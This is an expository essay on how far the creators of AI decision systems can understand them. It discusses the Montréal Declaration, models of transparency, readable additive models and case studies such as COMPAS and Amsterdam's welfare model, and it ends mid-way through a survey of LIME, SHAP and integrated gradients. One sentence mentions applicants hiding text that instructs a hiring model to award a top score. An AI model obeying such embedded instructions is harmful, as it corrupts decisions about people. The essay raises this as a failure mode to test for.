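# How far the creators of an AI system can understand decisions that affect a person's life or reputation

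## What it means for creators to understand a decision process

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sets out ten ethical principles for people who build, use, regulate or object to AI systems. Université de Montréal launched the work on 3 November 2017 and published the results of the public consultation a year later. According to its official website, about 15 workshops brought together more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people. The drafting team came mostly from Quebec universities and included philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind most current AI. The Declaration has no legal force, and its drafters describe it as open guidance that should be revised as knowledge and techniques change.

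The fifth principle, on democratic participation, begins by requiring that AI processes that make decisions affecting "a person's life, quality of life, or reputation" be "intelligible" to their creators, meaning that the creators must be able to understand them. Banks use such processes to score loan applicants, welfare agencies to flag claims as suspicious, employers to sort applications, and hospitals to rank patients by risk. A chatbot that falsely tells a stranger that a named man has a criminal record arguably falls under the requirement too, since he could lose his job over the claim even though he never applied for anything.

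"Creators" covers more people than the programmers. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish the owners of a system from the implementers who design, train, document and maintain it, and they count outside contractors as implementers. Suppliers of parts are creators too. Creators have to understand the whole decision process, which includes the model, the cut-offs, the surrounding software and everything else between the data about a person and the result for them.

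The Declaration's glossary defines a system as intelligible if someone with the necessary knowledge can follow how it works, "meaning its mathematical model and the processes that determine it". Under this clause, a competent engineer has to be able to follow the system, but it need not be clear to a layperson.

Under a separate clause, decisions of this kind should always be justifiable in language that the people affected understand. This means disclosing the most important factors, in the form we would demand of a human who made the same decision. A decision can be intelligible without being justifiable. For example, a lender's engineers may know that their model marks down applicants from certain postcodes but have no reason for it that they would be willing to give an applicant. It is harder to find a decision that is justifiable but not intelligible. A clerk can always write a plausible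 letter attributing a refusal to late payments, but if nobody knows whether late payments contributed to the refusal, the letter does not report a reason behind the decision, and the glossary's definition of a justified decision requires one.

The Declaration also requires that people be able to check at all times that a system does what its makers programmed it to do and what its operators use it to do. People can do much of this checking from outside, by comparing the system's results with its task. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) retells an old and probably apocryphal story that shows the limits of this method. A neural network learned to sort photographs of friendly and enemy tanks correctly, but it sorted them by the weather, because all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. Testing it on more photographs from the same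 two days would not have exposed the problem, because it would have sorted those correctly too.

### Models, parameters and training

In this field, a model is a calculation that turns pieces of information about a case, called input variables, into an output. For example, a lender's model might have three input variables: yearly income in thousands of dollars, the number of late payments in the past two years, and the share of the credit limit in use. The numbers here are invented, but many real credit scores have this form.

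z = −2.0 − 0.03 × income + 0.6 × late payments + 2.0 × share of limit in use

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant earns $40,000, has paid late twice and uses half of her credit limit. Her z is −2.0 − 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.0 = −1.0, which the lower line converts into a 27% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so she gets no loan.

The numbers −2.0, −0.03, 0.6 and 2.0 are the model's parameters. A program set them through training, rather than anyone at the lender entering them by hand. It started from arbitrary values, compared the resulting estimates with what thousands of past borrowers did, and repeatedly adjusted the values to reduce the errors. Setting a model's parameters from data in this way is called machine learning. A manager chose the 20% cut-off, which is part of the decision process but not part of the model.

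A neural network chains many small calculations together. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) starts with the perceptron of 1958, which outputs one if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and zero otherwise. Modern networks stack thousands or millions of comparable units in layers, and each layer's outputs, called activations, become the next layer's inputs. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

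A language model is a neural network, usually with billions of parameters, that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it to follow instructions, partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers similar to high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a software vendor uses a language model to screen job applicants, though the model may have had no training in hiring. The vendor's program sends the model a job description, an application and an instruction to rate the match from 1 to 10. Ordinary code then extracts the number from the reply and forwards every applicant who scored 7 or more to a recruiter.

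### A weak and a strong reading

The glossary's definition is easy to satisfy if it is read weakly. Engineers who train a neural network know its mathematical model, since they chose the layers and can write out every equation and print every parameter. They also know the process that determined it, because they picked the data and the training method. By this standard, the loan formula is intelligible, and any language model is intelligible to the company that trained it.

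On the strong reading, creators must understand the calculation that training produced. They must know what it does with the information about a person and why it gave this person this result. The difference between the readings matches a distinction in Creel's article. A machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it, and researchers have used "transparency" for knowledge of either. Creel points out that an engineer can trace how every unit in a smaller network responds to a new image, and so predict how the network will classify it. The engineer may still be unable to tell why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

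The weak reading has some support as an interpretation. The glossary describes training as the process by which systems build a model from data, so "the processes that determine it" could well mean only training. It also seems unlikely that a team that included Bengio meant to bar deep networks from banks and hospitals, and the glossary credits deep learning with the latest breakthroughs in AI.

But on the weak reading, every trained network meets the requirement, so it excludes nothing. The drafters also wrote "must" here, where they wrote only "should always" about justifying decisions to the public. The clause concerns processes that make decisions, and a loan decision comes from the trained model rather than from its training. Zednik describes a practice that is hard to reconcile with the weak reading. Developers typically have access to all the parameter values, yet they are often the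 first to ask for further explanation, because they want to show that the system does what it should or find out why it does not.

Developers also use "understand" in the strong sense when they discuss their own systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He explains that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training method, and that the mechanisms emerge from these, much as a plant grows along a trellis. Anthropic's engineers knew their equations and their recipe, so his statement would be false if he meant "understand" in the weak sense.

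The Declaration allows that people can interpret its principles in different ways, though not "in just any way". The strong reading is better because it gives the clause a purpose. But it needs a limit, since no one can or needs to hold billions of parameters in mind.

The ambiguity also appears in practical guidance. Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux (2021) turned the principles into a questionnaire for project teams in *Ethical reflection guide on AIS*, written on behalf of the research network Obvia. One item is whether the system meets standards of explicability, so that its designers and various users can understand it. The team ticks a box on a scale from "A lot" to "No", then explains its rating and suggests improvements. A team that adopts the weak reading can tick "A lot" for every network it trains. The item also covers both designers and users with one rating, although they need to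 understand different things.

### Five questions for a specification

A specification works better if it lists questions whose answers someone can check. Five questions cover the topic: how the system came about, what general rule it follows, why this person got this result, what change would alter the result, and where the system fails.

Explaining how the loan model came about requires identifying the past borrowers in the training data, the years they cover and what counted as a default. The lender knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the people it turned away would have, so the model extrapolates for applicants who resemble the people it turned away. The vendor of the hiring tool can describe its own instruction, its cut-off and any extra training. It depends on another company for information about the text used to train the underlying language model, and that company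 may not disclose it.

The formula and the cut-off are the loan model's complete general rule. Anyone on the team can see that a late payment adds 0.6 to z whatever the applicant earns, and can argue about whether that is sensible. The vendor of the hiring tool wrote an instruction in plain English, but the instruction is an input to the model, not its rule. With an instruction to value relevant experience, for example, the parameters still determine how much a two-year gap to care for a parent counts against an applicant, and how an unfamiliar university compares with a famous one. The vendor has not read this out of the parameters. As Zednik remarks, the patterns that stand for abstract properties in deep networks often explain more than individual parameter values do. Creators have to find the rule by experiment or by examining the network's internals.

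The applicant in the example did not get her loan because of the credit she already uses. Her two late payments added 1.2 to her z and her income subtracted the same amount, so her credit use decided the outcome. This arithmetic fully explains the decision. The language model, if asked why it rated an application at 4, will also produce a fluent and quite possibly sensible answer. But nobody can tell by reading that answer whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the rating.

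For the loan model, finding a change that alters the result takes a few minutes with a calculator. With one late payment instead of two, the applicant's estimated risk drops to 17% and she gets the loan. She would also get it, barely, with an income of $53,000, or if she used 30% of her credit limit instead of half. Creators of the hiring tool have to run a paired-change test, in which they submit the same application twice with a single difference, such as the name or the year of graduation, and compare the ratings. Developers commonly let language models choose words partly at random, so an unchanged application may get a 6 one day and a 7 the next, and the test needs many repetitions. Even then, it covers only the differences that somebody thought to try.

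A list of the conditions under which a system fails is never complete. A loan model may fail on applicants unlike its past borrowers, such as recent immigrants without a credit history, or during a recession if its training data doesn't include one. It can also fail when its inputs are wrong, as in Zednik's example of a bank teller who enters a date of birth in the wrong order. The hiring tool may fail on unusual page layouts, applications in a second language, or hidden text in which an applicant tells the model to award a 10. These are guesses until someone tests for them, and a specification should label them as guesses.

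### What gets in the way

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell names three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and governments, most people's lack of training in reading code, and a mismatch between how machine learning optimises over a vast number of dimensions at once and how human beings reason. Secrecy and lack of training largely explain why an applicant cannot understand a lender's model. They affect the lender's own engineers much less, although secrecy is a problem for those engineers too when they rent a model from someone else. Neither access nor skill removes the mismatch. Creel limits her analysis to opacity that affects skilled and knowledgeable people, which is the kind that matters most for a duty on creators.

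Creel divides transparency into functional, structural and run transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on a specific machine with specific data. Creel argues that each can exist without the others, disagreeing with earlier philosophers who thought that anyone able to break a program down into steps would understand its algorithm.

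The loan model is as transparent in function as a system can be, yet it can still go wrong without its creators noticing. Suppose a database update delivers the share of credit in use as 50 instead of 0.5. The last term of the formula is now 100, the estimated chance of default is practically 100%, and the lender starts to refuse nearly everyone who carries a balance. The formula has not changed, so only someone who looks at the input numbers will find the fault. In Creel's more troubling example at this level, the risk scores that courts use in bail and sentencing often draw on prior arrests, in a country where the chance of arrest for the same offence differs by race. To see this problem, one has to know how police and courts gathered the data, because it does not appear in the algorithm or the code.

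Experts can miss structural faults for years. Creel reports that scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, found coding errors unknown to their field by running the same model through two standard software packages and comparing the results. A program's function can also become obscure without machine learning. Climate modellers add local patches, or kludges, that make a program run but follow from no theory, and the rule the program actually follows gradually drifts from the official one. The same probably happens in old benefits and banking systems.

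With a large neural network, by contrast, much of the structure and the run can be inspected, because the code is short and orderly and a vendor can log every prompt and reply, but the learned function remains opaque. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) restates the scheme and notes that the useful form of transparency depends on the task. Investigating a refusal that makes no sense may require the log of a single run, whereas checking whether the hiring tool penalises career breaks requires knowledge of its function. Logs of individual runs, however many, provide that knowledge only if someone analyses them for the purpose.

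### How much understanding is enough

Most systems cannot be made completely transparent in every respect, but Creel argues that one form of transparency can be enough for a particular goal. Any assessment of creators' understanding therefore needs a standard for how much is enough. The philosopher Catherine Elgin describes understanding, roughly, as a commitment to a connected body of information that is based on fact, responds to evidence and lets a person draw inferences and perhaps act. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) build on her account in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They propose judging the understanding of people who decide whether to deploy the most advanced AI systems by what those people can do: reason from the evidence to the safety claims, explain the case in their own words, predict how it would hold up under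 changed conditions, challenge it, and revise it. Tomsett and colleagues similarly defined interpretability by the information that a person gains and can use.

For the creators of a decision process this comes down to predicting its decisions, finding the cause of an error and repairing it.

A prediction has to be made before the system runs. The hiring vendor's engineers might write down that a career break of under a year does not affect the rating, then test this on a few hundred pairs of applications that differ only in the break. If the ratings within pairs differ, the engineers did not understand the tool. The standard for accuracy has to be high, because when a tool rejects nine applicants in ten, someone who understands nothing about it can be right 90% of the time by always predicting rejection.

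Builders tend to feel the need to understand a system when they are looking for the cause of a problem. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) studies people who build systems out of several cooperating language models. One participant said that developers usually start to think about transparency when things do not go as expected. Another described using step-by-step traces of the models' exchange to go straight to the place where something went wrong. Such a trace locates the faulty step but does not explain why the model did what it did there. Waiting for unexpected results is also a poor policy when decisions concern people, because a wrongly refused benefit claim looks to the agency like any other refused claim.

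A repair succeeds if it removes the error without breaking anything else. Merely making a complaint go away does not show any understanding of the system. Zednik imagines a regulator who finds that a loan model links a foreign place of birth with high risk. Engineers cannot remove that link efficiently unless they know which variables inside the system carry it. They can delete place of birth from the inputs and retrain, but the link may return because a home address may convey much of the same information.

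Some gaps in understanding will remain, and some matter more than others. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people keep a register of what they do not fully understand, recording how well they understand each item and whether their decision depends on it. For most purposes, it is harmless if a hiring vendor knows little about the chips that run the language model. But if the vendor does not know how the tool treats career breaks, it has to find out, show good grounds for relying on someone who does know, or refrain from using the tool. The scheme is still a proposal. Barrett and colleagues applied it on paper to two scenarios and devised tests of understanding, but did not try those tests on actual decision-makers.

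### Why the duty falls on creators

Zednik uses the roles that Tomsett and colleagues defined to describe what other people need to know about a loan model. The teller who enters the data must know the right format for a date. The back-office employee who decides must know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which factors counted against her, and the regulator wants to know whether place of birth was one of them. They can all do their part without knowing how the model computes its output, but they cannot change the model. If the regulator finds discrimination, the engineers have to correct it, and they cannot do so if they do not understand the system either.

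A bank employee who explains a refusal, or a doctor who explains a diagnosis that came from software, passes on what the software's creators have supplied. If the creators have no reasons to give, whatever the employee or doctor tells the person concerned is a guess. Creel mentions diagnostic networks whose developers often cannot explain their outputs. Doctors cite this lack of explanation as a cause of their distrust, and they leave such systems unused even where the systems have been shown to reduce error.

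The Declaration considers it unreasonable to blame developers or users when a system causes harm despite being proven reliable and used as intended. It also holds that only human beings can bear responsibility for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations. It is debatable whether the demand for understanding is justified in every case, and the law in some fields imposes its own duties. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where a legal requirement to explain decisions prevents the use of opaque models. But excusing creators from blame for a wrongful refusal does not correct it, and the person refused still needs somebody who can find out what happened.

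## Building a model whose rules people can read

Developers who need to know what rule a model follows can choose a readable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. The loan formula with three input variables is an example. Banks and hospitals used such models long before machine learning became common, and newer training methods have made them much more accurate.

### Points, rules and curves

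A points-based score sorts each input variable into bands, gives points for each band and adds them up. For example, the IMPACT score estimates a heart transplant patient's risk of dying within a year of the operation. Its points for bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver works badly, change at 17.1, 34.2 and 68.4 micromoles per litre (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026, *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*). A doctor can do the sum on paper, but patients at 34.1 and 34.3 get different points although their bilirubin levels are practically the same.

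A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. A lender's list might refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past three months, then refuse anyone who has debts above half their income and has been in their job for less than a year, and approve everybody else. The only reason for each decision is the first rule that fits the applicant. Short lists are easy to check, but in a long list, a rule near the bottom applies only to people who didn't fit any earlier rule, so nobody can understand it on its own.

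Additive models are more flexible. Each input variable adds its own amount to a total, and the amount can follow a curve instead of a straight line. The total is usually in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The formula is:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

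The base, β₀, is the same for everyone. The curves f₁, f₂ and so on each turn the value of one variable into an amount. The last part adds amounts for a few selected pairs of variables, to account for cases where the effect of one depends on the other.

Suppose a lender has an additive model with three variables and no pairs, and that it produces these invented amounts for one applicant:

| Term | Amount |
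|---|---|
| Base | −1.0 |
| Debt ratio | +1.2 |
| Late payments | +0.9 |
| Years in job | −0.6 |
| Total | +0.5 |

Her chance of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%. Her debts raise it most, and her years in the job lower it. If her late payments added nothing, the total would be −0.4 and her risk about 40%.

The developers can also look at the whole curve behind each amount. Suppose the curve for late payments adds 0.9 for two late payments, 1.3 for three, and only 0.2 for four or more. The drop at the end looks wrong. A developer learns that the lender used to put borrowers with four late payments on a supervised repayment plan, so fewer of them defaulted. A new applicant with four late payments and no such plan is a bad risk, but if she otherwise resembles the woman in the table, the model estimates her chance of default at 45%. The developer raises the last step of the curve from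 0.2 to 1.3, which raises the new applicant's estimate to 71%. Scores for people with fewer than four late payments stay the same.

### The asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate method produced written rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had relied on the pattern to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their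 risk.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have treated pregnancy as protective, and nobody would have noticed. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, in which each variable has a fixed weight. This lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77 on one dataset. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

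Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 of the project's patients. Their method first builds the best model without pairs of features, then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. It kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, for a total of 56 terms. Asthma lowered the predicted risk again, and this time anyone who scrolled through the graphs could see it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason, and the original project had missed both. In a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too.

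A developer can delete the asthma term, or redraw it with a doctor's help so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The method centres every term on an average of zero, so deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall. The additive model had the highest AUC of the five models compared, at 0.857, although plain logistic regression reached 0.843 on the same patients.

Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare with the care they actually get. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the repaired version.

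### COMPAS and Rudin's argument

COMPAS is a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the formula secret. The questionnaire has 137 items, though the company has said the reoffending score uses only a few of them. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. It was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for a formula with two variables, age and number of previous convictions.

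Another group, which included the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, had a program search the Broward County data for the best short list of rules. The list it found predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. It is about as accurate as COMPAS.

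These results come from a single county, and being wrong about a third of the time is a poor record for any tool that affects someone's liberty. They are also weaker evidence against complex models than they may seem, because COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret. But the courts gained no accuracy from using a secret model. A legislator can read the rule list, see that it treats young men differently from young women, and object.

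Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Her main objection to such explanations, including the attribution scores that many companies use, is that they must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. She also argued that readable models are not generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables, since many different models usually fit such data about equally well and one of them is likely to be readable. People who can read a model also find mistakes in the data, as Caruana's group did, and fixing those mistakes can improve the next version.

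Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) give weaker advice in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, recommending readable models whenever performance requirements allow. They imagine a diagnostic tool that errs 2% of the time and can't explain its conclusions, and a physician who errs 15% of the time but can explain their reasoning. They expect most people to hesitate over the tool. But with a gap that large, many patients could reasonably prefer the tool, so Rudin's position depends heavily on how much accuracy people give up by using a readable model.

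### How much accuracy a readable model costs

In medical data, readable models often predict about as accurately as black boxes. Pigot and colleagues studied 50,356 US heart transplant patients, training models on transplants from 2000 to 2016 and testing them on patients from 2020 to 2022. An explainable boosting machine, a common type of additive model with pairs, had an AUC of 0.647. The neural network, two kinds of tree-based black box and two simpler models scored between 0.619 and 0.646. All of these scores are low, so the data may contain little for a complex model to find. In Caruana's second study, on hospital readmissions, the models predicted better but were again nearly equal. The additive model scored 0.783, and boosted trees, a black box that adds up many small decision trees, scored 0.784.

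A readable model without terms for pairs of variables can do much worse when variables interact strongly. On a standard dataset of bicycle rentals, Koike (2026), in *BAM*, found that an additive model's typical error was 99.8 rentals without pairs and 49.4 with them. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the same data and explains why. On working days rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they rise to one broad peak around midday. A single curve for the hour of day has to average the two patterns, so it fits neither. On Koike's diabetes data, by contrast, allowing pairs raised the AUC only from 0.829 to 0.831.

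Tabular foundation models are now the strongest competitors to readable models. Developers train these neural networks in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. Given a new table with known outcomes, such as past loans, the network can then predict the outcomes of new rows without further training. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models on small datasets where the task was to predict a number. The foundation model TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, an explainable boosting machine 2.26 and XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, 3.30, where lower is better. The explainable boosting machine, which is the readable model, therefore ranked above XGBoost, a black box that many companies use, but below TabPFN. The researchers had also used TabPFN to choose which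 pairs of features the readable model would combine, which helped its result.

Foundation models have improved quickly since TabPFN. TabArena, a public leaderboard with 51 datasets, gives each model a chess-style Elo rating based on how often it beats the others. A basic random forest, an older tree-based method, has a fixed rating of 1000. *TabArena* (2025) put the best versions of three kinds of boosted trees between 1446 and 1532. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the foundation model LimiX-2 led the board in November 2026 with 1998. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another foundation model that reached 1676 and came only 11th out of 99. Ratings from different years aren't strictly comparable because the field of competitors changes, but foundation models are now clearly ahead of boosted trees.

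Elo ratings exaggerate the practical difference, however, because a model gets the same credit for a narrow win as for a wide one. In the 2025 results, a neural network called RealMLP led XGBoost by 123 points. Yet switching to the best model for each dataset would have reduced RealMLP's errors by 6.4% on average and XGBoost's by 9.1%. A bank that makes millions of loans may still care about a gap that small. For a welfare office with a few thousand applications a year, errors in the records probably matter more.

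Developers can find out whether a readable model predicts as well as an unreadable one on their own data by training both and comparing them on recent cases. They should try several readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking for yes-or-no outcomes, such as default or fraud. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short equations usually came first.

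Developers can also make foundation models partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last step of such a network with a weighted average of the known outcomes, so a developer can see which past borrowers counted towards a prediction and how much. Accuracy on 55 datasets stayed level with existing foundation models. But the network's earlier layers, which nobody can read, still determine which borrowers count as similar.

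Additive models are hardly an option for images and free text. The brightness of one pixel in an X-ray means almost nothing by itself, because a tumour is a pattern across thousands of pixels. In a job application, the word "managed" means something different in "managed a team of forty" than in "managed to attend most shifts". These examples limit Rudin's claim about accuracy more than they refute it, since the claim was mainly about data with meaningful variables. But a company that screens written applications cannot get a readable model just by deciding to have one.

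### When people can no longer read the model

An additive model can become too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built one for hospital readmissions with 4,456 terms, and reading them all at a minute per graph would take more than nine working days. The researchers showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients, and estimated that fewer than 100 usually matter for any one person. Those terms are enough to explain a single prediction, but a fault like the asthma term could go unnoticed among the thousands of others. Shorter models sometimes perform just as well. In the heart transplant study, the explainable boosting machine had 42 terms, and Pigot and colleagues could detect no difference in accuracy between it and a paper-style chart with 11.

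Pairs of variables are harder to read than single variables. The model represents each pair as a surface, which developers usually view as a coloured map. Koike finds that these maps are often so irregular that an expert can't check them against what is known about the subject. A variable that appears in several pairs also no longer has a single graph of its effect. *Interpretability-by-Design* instead uses separate curves for separate situations, such as one for bicycle rentals on working days and one for rentals on days off. In a test with 25 people, participants answered questions about a model more accurately from such curves than from coloured maps.

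Correlated variables cause a subtler problem. For the first of the three readmission patients, the four largest terms were the number of hospital stays ever, in the past twelve months, in the past six and in the past three. A stay last month counts in all four, so no single graph shows what one more stay does to the patient's risk. The training program can also divide the effect among such variables in many ways that predict almost equally well. If a lender's model contains both total debt and monthly repayments, one version might give all the weight to debt and another split it evenly. An applicant who asked which had counted against her would get a different answer from each version. Deleting a suspicious term may not help much, since its effect can return through a correlated variable, as with place of birth and home address.

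Finally, people can understand a graph only as well as they understand the variable on its axis. Many lenders buy a credit score from an outside agency. If a lender's own model adds 0.7 for a low score, its developers know what the model does with the score but not why the applicant has it. The same problem arises when a language model rates a job application for "communication skills" and a simple points score then uses the rating. Even ordinary measurements can be misleading. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients were recorded with a heart rate of 0, apparently because hospitals entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. Caruana and colleagues noticed this because the graph had a strange shape.

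### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took great care to build a readable model for screening welfare applications, but dropped it after a trial on real applicants. The model, Smart Check, picked out applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how journalists tested the model. Both describe Smart Check as an explainable boosting machine.

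The model had 15 input variables, among them the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnic background. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

In a first test, which had no consequences for applicants, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men more often than women. The developers then changed the training to give less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation, and more weight to those in which one had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. On the test data, the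 difference between the nationalities almost disappeared.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an official Dutch listing, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of its earlier errors. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

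The developers could calculate any applicant's score and see what each variable contributed, but they failed to predict how the model would treat groups of applicants. That depends on how the 15 values are distributed within each group and on which applications contain errors, and the graphs show neither. The training data also reflected the caseworkers' judgement, which the city admitted was subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this is why the model flagged too many applications, and that a higher threshold would have solved the problem. Its journalists found the reversal between groups harder to explain.

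It was also unclear what equal treatment meant. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But 39.6% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so a flag was less reliable for the Dutch. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a political choice that the city would have had to make however readable the model was.

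Readability did help in other ways. The city could give several versions of the model to journalists, who built an imaginary applicant and watched how the score changed. The project manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but the alderman for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

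## Explaining the output of a model that cannot be read directly

Many companies use boosted trees or neural networks, whose full calculations no person can follow. Developers can still run these models as often as they like, and several methods use such runs to explain a trained model's individual outputs. Most of these methods produce attributions, scores for how much each input variable contributed to one output. An attribution chart resembles the table of amounts from an additive model, but an additive model adds those amounts to produce its output, while attributions come from a separate calculation that may not accurately describe the model.

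### Four ways to explain one output

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single decision by approximating how the model behaves on similar cases. Suppose a model has rejected a job application. LIME makes thousands of copies of the application with random words deleted and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The formula gives a weight to each of perhaps ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words mattered, and it found more than 90% of those words. They also warn that no simple formula will fit if the model's behaviour changes sharply even between very similar cases. LIME can't detect some causes at all. For example, if a model labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, hiding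 patches of the picture won't reveal this.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each of them adds. In Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, the input variables are the team, and the winnings are the difference between this person's output and a baseline, such as the average output for past applicants. Imagine starting from the baseline and filling in the applicant's real values one variable at a time. Each variable changes the output by an amount that can depend on which values are already in place. Its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

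φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of variables, and the sum covers every set S of variables that leaves out variable i. v(S) is the model's average output when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each extra variable, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

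Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine three properties: the scores account for the whole output, a missing variable scores zero, and a variable's score never falls if the model changes so that the variable adds at least as much as before in every combination with the other variables. The proof applies only once someone has defined "missing", and different definitions produce different scores.

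A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one variable moves a tiny amount and all the others stay where they are. Developers need access to a network's parameters to calculate it, so a vendor that rents a language model usually can't, and tree models have no useful gradient because their outputs move in steps. A gradient can also be close to zero for a variable that matters a great deal, for example where a risk curve has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the case. Their method is called integrated gradients:

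attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The applicant's values are x and the baseline's are b, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant.

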